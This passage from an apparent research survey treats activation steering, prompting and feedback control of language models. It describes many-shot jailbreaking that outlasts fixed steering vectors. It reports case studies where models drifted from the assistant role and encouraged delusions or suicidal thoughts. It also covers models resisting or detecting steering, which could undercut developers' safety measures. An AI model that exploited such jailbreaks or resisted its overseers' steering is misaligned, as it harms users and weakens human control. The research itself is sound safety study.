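| Difference of averages | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 46% |

Steering with the difference of averages added the concept just as well in the other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. A developer who checked only for the concept would have missed this. PSR was much less affected, perhaps because it steers only where the activations indicate that steering is needed.

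Reading a feature can also be more robust than steering it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) varied the example requests for vectors that switch which software tool a model calls. Paraphrasing the requests made little difference, but ambiguous requests and unfamiliar kinds of request weakened steering more than they weakened reading the model's choice. So a controller may still detect an error that its vector can no longer correct.

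### How examples and vectors add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for how prompts and steering vectors combine. It describes a model as if it assigned probabilities to two possibilities: c, that it should show some behaviour, such as answering like a narcissist, and c′, that it should not. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt count as evidence for c, and a steering vector changes the starting probability of c.

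The two effects add up when expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of c divided by the probability of c′:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the model's initial inclination, while a and γ are the weights on steering and examples, respectively. With α between 0 and 1, each new example has less effect than the one before. The sigmoid function turns the log-odds into a probability.

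The steering term is linear because we assume that a linear probe can recover the log-odds of c from an activation. Adding m copies of the steering vector then changes the probe's output by m times a constant, whatever the prompt. The examples term comes from Bayes' rule, in which each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength and so adds to the log-odds.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N. The table gives the probability of the behaviour.

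| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds less than two percentage points without examples, but 38 points with 16. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the number of examples passes

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

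which is 36 without steering, 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Near this crossover point, a slight change in either the prompt or the vector can flip the model's usual answer. A vector that seems to do almost nothing in tests with short prompts could therefore have a large effect in a long conversation.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas and up to 128 examples. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They fitted the four constants using some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results.

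The formula describes averages over many prompts, so a vector can push individual prompts the wrong way even when the formula holds. It also applies only within a limited range of strengths, because very strong steering moves the activations outside the region where the linear assumption works. On one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The main tests involved two possible answers, so it is uncertain how well the formula describes a property such as formality, which varies by degrees throughout a text.

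The formula predicts that a fixed vector only delays failure against hostile requests. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model doing what it should refuse to do. In the case above, steering against the behaviour with a strength of −1 raises the crossover point from 36 examples to 64, so an attacker with room for more still succeeds. A controller that measured the log-odds could steer harder as the examples accumulated, keeping the probability of the behaviour low until the steering became too strong for the model to handle.

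### Drift in long conversations

A prompt's effect can weaken over a long conversation even when nobody is attacking it. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), the first message set how strongly a model should hold a value such as benevolence, but the model's answers gradually drifted back towards neutral over 100 turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

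A steering vector might last longer than a system prompt because developers can apply it afresh at every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B and five concepts, measuring the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, from 93% to 80% with the paper's own steering method, and from 52% to 37% with Linear-AcT, another steering method.

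The prompt and the new method failed differently. Replies under the system prompt stayed fluent but lost the concept. With the new method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline must have come from fluency. A monitor that checks only for the concept would detect the prompt's failure but miss the new method's loss of fluency.

*DIAL* (2026) also found that the effect of steering every token weakened over ten turns. Its method was trained only on single replies, and training it on longer contexts reduced the weakening. This suggests that part of the drift comes from a mismatch between training and use, which a developer can fix without feedback.

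Frequent edits can also accumulate, because a language model stores the results of its earlier computations, including edited ones, and reuses them for later tokens. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which editing at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Its own method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to reduce expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning. It removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. A random vector of the same length, added in the same places, did not have these effects. The test covered only single answers, not conversations.

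Another way to limit accumulation is to intervene only when an activation leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that indicates how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. The paper's method, activation capping, limits movement away from that role. This works like LiSeCo with a minimum score. Control engineers call the range in which such a controller does nothing a dead zone.

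In case studies, models left the assistant role after a single hostile prompt, after slow escalation by the user, or because of the subject of the conversation. Some then reinforced delusions, encouraged people to isolate themselves, or encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed these conversations with activation capping, the models behaved less harmfully and stayed closer to their usual role.

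The replays reused the original user messages, although a real user would have responded differently to the new replies. They therefore show that capping improves the answers to a given set of messages, but not how a live conversation would develop. They also don't show how often capping would interfere with a harmless request for the model to play a character, which could produce similar readings.

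### Robots with disturbed cameras and grippers

Robots give a clearer measure of success than conversations, because a robot either completes its task or fails. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* tested steering on models that predict future camera images and the robot's movements. The researchers changed the camera's angle, moved the gripper's starting position or added random noise to the images.

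The steering vectors came from comparing activations in good and bad conditions, such as clean and noisy images. One method added the average difference at a fixed strength. The other, WA-LQR, measured the activations and used a version of the regulator in A-LQR to choose each correction. One model was also tested with a prompt that broke the task into smaller steps. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

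| Model and disturbance | No steering | Prompt | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46 | 47 | 49 | 59 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61 | 61 | 63 | 73 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 27 | 1 | 67 | 59 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 66 | – | 66 | 72 |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 16 | – | 43 | 49 |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48 | – | 41 | 51 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72 | – | 72 | 75 |
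| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59 | – | 38 | 56 |

WA-LQR did better than the fixed vector in seven of the eight rows. The difference in any one row is uncertain, since each Cosmos-Policy average comes from 150 attempts and has a standard error of about four percentage points. The pattern across rows is better evidence that feedback helps than any single row is.

The exception, image noise on Cosmos-Policy, fits the theory if the noise had a similar effect on the activations each time. A constant correction of the right size can then work as well as feedback. But the right size was hard to find. The fixed vector succeeded 67% of the time at a strength of 0.1, compared with 51% at 0.05, 33% at 0.15 and 0% at 0.2. The 67% was the best result in a sweep over the same five tasks, so it probably overstates how well the vector would do on new ones. The researchers didn't publish a similar sweep for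 WA-LQR, so its sensitivity to settings is unclear.

On LingBot-VA, neither method helped much, but the fixed vector did more harm. With noisy images, it lowered the success rate from 59% to 38%, while WA-LQR left it nearly unchanged at 56%. The researchers had predicted this model would be hard to steer because a flat boundary could not cleanly separate its activations under good and bad conditions. Across models and tasks, steering helped more where the separation was cleaner, so a developer can check for separation before trying to steer.

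The prompt's poor results are weak evidence about prompting in general, because dividing a task into steps gives the model no information about a tilted camera or a noisy image. On noisy images, the prompt lowered the success rate almost to zero.

### A common test for all three places

None of these comparisons tests input, activation and output interventions under one protocol, for either text or images. Yang and colleagues come closest for text, comparing prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning, but they don't include an output filter. For video, Hong and colleagues compare edits to the text embedding and the weights, also without an output filter.

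A common test would need to apply an open-loop and a closed-loop method to each of the inputs, activations and outputs, using the same model and requests. Researchers would first tune the methods to have the same effect under ordinary conditions. They would then introduce the disturbances without retuning, as Ding and colleagues do, and measure both the target behaviour and unrelated abilities.

Scoring filters would require particular care. If a model gives the desired kind of answer to 60 of 100 requests and a perfect filter blocks the other 40 answers, every delivered answer is correct, but 40 requests go unanswered. The score should therefore cover all requests and penalize blocked answers, retries and delays. The judge should also be independent of the sensors that the closed-loop methods use.

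## Does the model itself undo an intervention?

A plant can contain its own feedback. If a driver nudges the wheel of a car with automatic lane-keeping, the car steers back, because its controller treats the nudge as a disturbance. A language model might respond similarly to a steering vector. Later layers could counteract the vector before the model picks a token, or the model could correct itself after writing some off-target text.

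### Restarting in the middle of an answer

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections of the second kind. It defines endogenous steering resistance (ESR) as a model's recovery, partway through an answer, from steering towards an irrelevant subject.

They asked five models to explain 38 everyday tasks, such as adding fractions or organising a closet. They boosted one unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder at every token of the answer. They left out features that the request would normally activate, and abstract features, whose effect on the text is harder to recognise.

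Weak boosts had hardly any effect, and strong ones produced gibberish. McKenzie and colleagues therefore looked for the strength, for each feature, at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply into attempts and scored them separately. It counted a new attempt only if the reply explicitly started over, with words such as "Wait, that's not right".

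*Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026) reports a case in which Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. The model began by saying that the method depends "on the position of the bodies" and discussed standing, sitting and lying. It then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The paper describes the second attempt as "completely ignoring" the distraction, but that attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which concerns the bending of light.

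Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. About half of the restarts improved the answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models all had rates below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered replies. ESR doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors computed from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6%, although that test had only 278 replies.

Size alone may not explain the difference between models. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, partly because that layer gave clearer examples of ESR. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, so the larger model had over three times as many layers left in which to respond to the steering.

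### Detecting an error and resisting the vector

A model might restart because it detects the steering vector itself, or only because its text so far is off-topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into new answers, then let Llama-3.3-70B continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same requests, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The comparison overstates the gap because it excluded requests on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

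Off-topic words are therefore enough to trigger a restart. In control terms, this is delayed feedback from the output. The vector also makes the correction less likely to succeed.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector is still active. The new, relevant text may keep the answer on topic, because each token becomes part of the next input. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 ESR episodes. They gave the steered model a relevant opening, written without steering and equal in length to the text that had followed the restart, and scored only what came after it.

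| Text under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No relevant opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a relevant opening | 30.4 |
| Original text after the restart | 54.5 |

The relevant opening accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the particular words of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of the rest. An episode counted as ESR only if the later attempt was better than the first, so the original text was selected for success, while the new continuations were not.

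### What changes the number of restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in self-correction by comparing normal answers with answers shuffled between requests. They found 26 features that responded differently to the two, and set these features to zero during steering. In a separate test, they instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

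| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Self-monitoring instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by 25% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not have this effect, so the selected features probably contribute to restarts. But most restarts still occurred without them. The selected features also don't form a simple off-topic detector, since about half were at least as active on matched answers as on mismatched ones. Removing either that half or the rest alone reduced restarts.

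The effect is less certain on new questions. In a test with 20 of them, removing all 26 features lowered the ESR rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but this was a drop from 12 replies to 9, out of about 239 in each condition.

The self-monitoring instruction more than quadrupled the number of restarts. With the instruction, about 47% of restarts improved the answer, compared with 51% without it.

Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial answers that went off-topic, admitted the mistake and started again. They trained only on the correction, so that the model wouldn't learn to go off-topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of successful restarts stayed flat. The model may have learned the wording of a correction without becoming better at correcting. Training while a steering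 vector is active might work better, but they didn't test this.

### Compensation by later layers

Research on the other kind of correction, in which later layers counteract a change, began with damaging models rather than steering them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it less. Together, these two effects made up for about 70% of the loss at middle layers.

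In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found that later parts of the model compensated in several model families. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model have then made up 0.3 of the 0.5 lost. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

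Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the activation by 10%, normalisation enlarges what remains by about 11%, without needing any mechanism for detecting damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest needs none either. They identified one or two neurons in each of four models that carry much of the signal for whether a statement is true. They then varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct answer. For most of the parts they examined, the contribution followed a straight line:

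contribution = own + γ·λ

A neuron with own = 2 and γ = −3 normally contributes −1, which counts against the correct answer. If a researcher removes the signal, the neuron contributes +2. Its formula has not changed, although it appears to compensate for the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope for 68 of the 81 parts that the signal could reach. The slope was negative in 52 of those 68, so these parts counteracted the signal.

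The same formula could explain why some backup parts look inactive until something fails. With own = 3 and γ = −3, a part contributes 0 normally and 3 when the signal is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, where known backup heads seemed unimportant in the intact model but important once the main heads were removed.

A fixed slope is consistent with feedback, because a proportional controller also has a fixed gain and is always active, but it rules out an emergency system that switches on only after damage. These parts also have no setpoint for the right answer, since they oppose the signal whether or not it is correct. If steering acts through the same signal, they would presumably oppose part of the steering too.

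### What happens to a steering vector

Steering vectors seem to fade. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the change along the original direction shrank rapidly over later layers. The steered activations also became more similar in direction to the unsteered ones.

Neither measurement alone proves that the model corrects the change. A vector can change direction and still affect the answer, and a constant change makes less difference to an activation's direction as the activation grows. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) offers more direct evidence from diffusion language models. It steered the models' internal estimate of how far generation had progressed. Most of the resulting error had disappeared by the final layers, but the most extreme changes persisted.

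Small changes may also have little effect because many nearby activations lead to almost the same output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions of such activations, with boundaries that were sharper later in training and in larger models. A steering vector would have little effect until it moved the activation across a boundary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that the model is more robust to small changes when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

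Larger models might therefore be harder to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect as model size increased, and suggested that the additional computation outweighs the vector's effect. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and the test covered three models from one family.

### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

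Some models can detect a vector before it has changed their text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a concept into its activations. It sometimes reported the injection immediately and named the concept, so it could not have inferred them from its own answer.

Yes-or-no tests can be misleading, however. Hahami and colleagues found that strong vectors made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injection, but the vectors had almost exactly the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In a harder test that avoided this problem, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained the injection. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the researchers had added the vector in an early layer.

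Other results conflict. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open models detected vectors at moderate rates with no false alarms. It traces this to features that respond to the vector and suppress a default answer of "no". Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models and found that none did better than chance at reporting whether someone had altered their computation. A linear probe detected the alteration from the same activations with 75% to 95.8% accuracy, so the models contained the information but didn't report it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that detection depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement.

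Detecting an intervention reliably doesn't protect a model from it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the fine-tuned models towards wrong answers to factual questions. In all five, the steering success rate was 4 to 25 percentage points higher than before the fine-tuning.

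This increase arose partly because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. The fine-tuning may also have weakened the models in other ways. Still, Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the detection signal leads to a verbal report but doesn't counteract the vector, so in control terms, the training added a sensor but didn't connect it to an actuator.

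### Wanted and unwanted steering

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect a model against an attacker's vector but could also interfere with a developer's safety measures, since the model cannot distinguish between them. Explicit ESR is currently too rare to have much of either effect. Even with the self-monitoring instruction, about 85% of steered replies didn't restart and improve.

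Those figures exclude recovery without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to replies that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Recovery without an explicit restart could therefore be common or rare.

Their tests also covered only irrelevant subjects. A vector that makes an answer more cautious or polite usually leaves it on topic, so the text is less likely to prompt a restart. Later layers could still compensate and weaken the vector's effect. A controller like S-PID, which measures feature strength at every layer, would then steer more strongly, and the two corrections would work against each other. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that even when the vector was built into the weights, later fine-tuning sometimes restored the original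 behaviour, although the change to the weights remained.

Unlike vectors, prompts supply the goal to which the model returns. In the probability example, the user's question stayed in the context, so the text about body positions conflicted with it. If the prompt had asked for an explanation of probability using body positions, the same text would have been correct and the model would have had no reason to restart. A prompt can therefore change the setpoint of the model's own feedback, whereas a vector that conflicts with the prompt acts as a disturbance.

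This is a reason to combine a vector with a prompt that asks for the same thing, so that any self-correction supports the steering. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the two together worked better than either alone on instructions about format and language. Their result is consistent with this reasoning, but they did not test whether reduced resistance was the cause.
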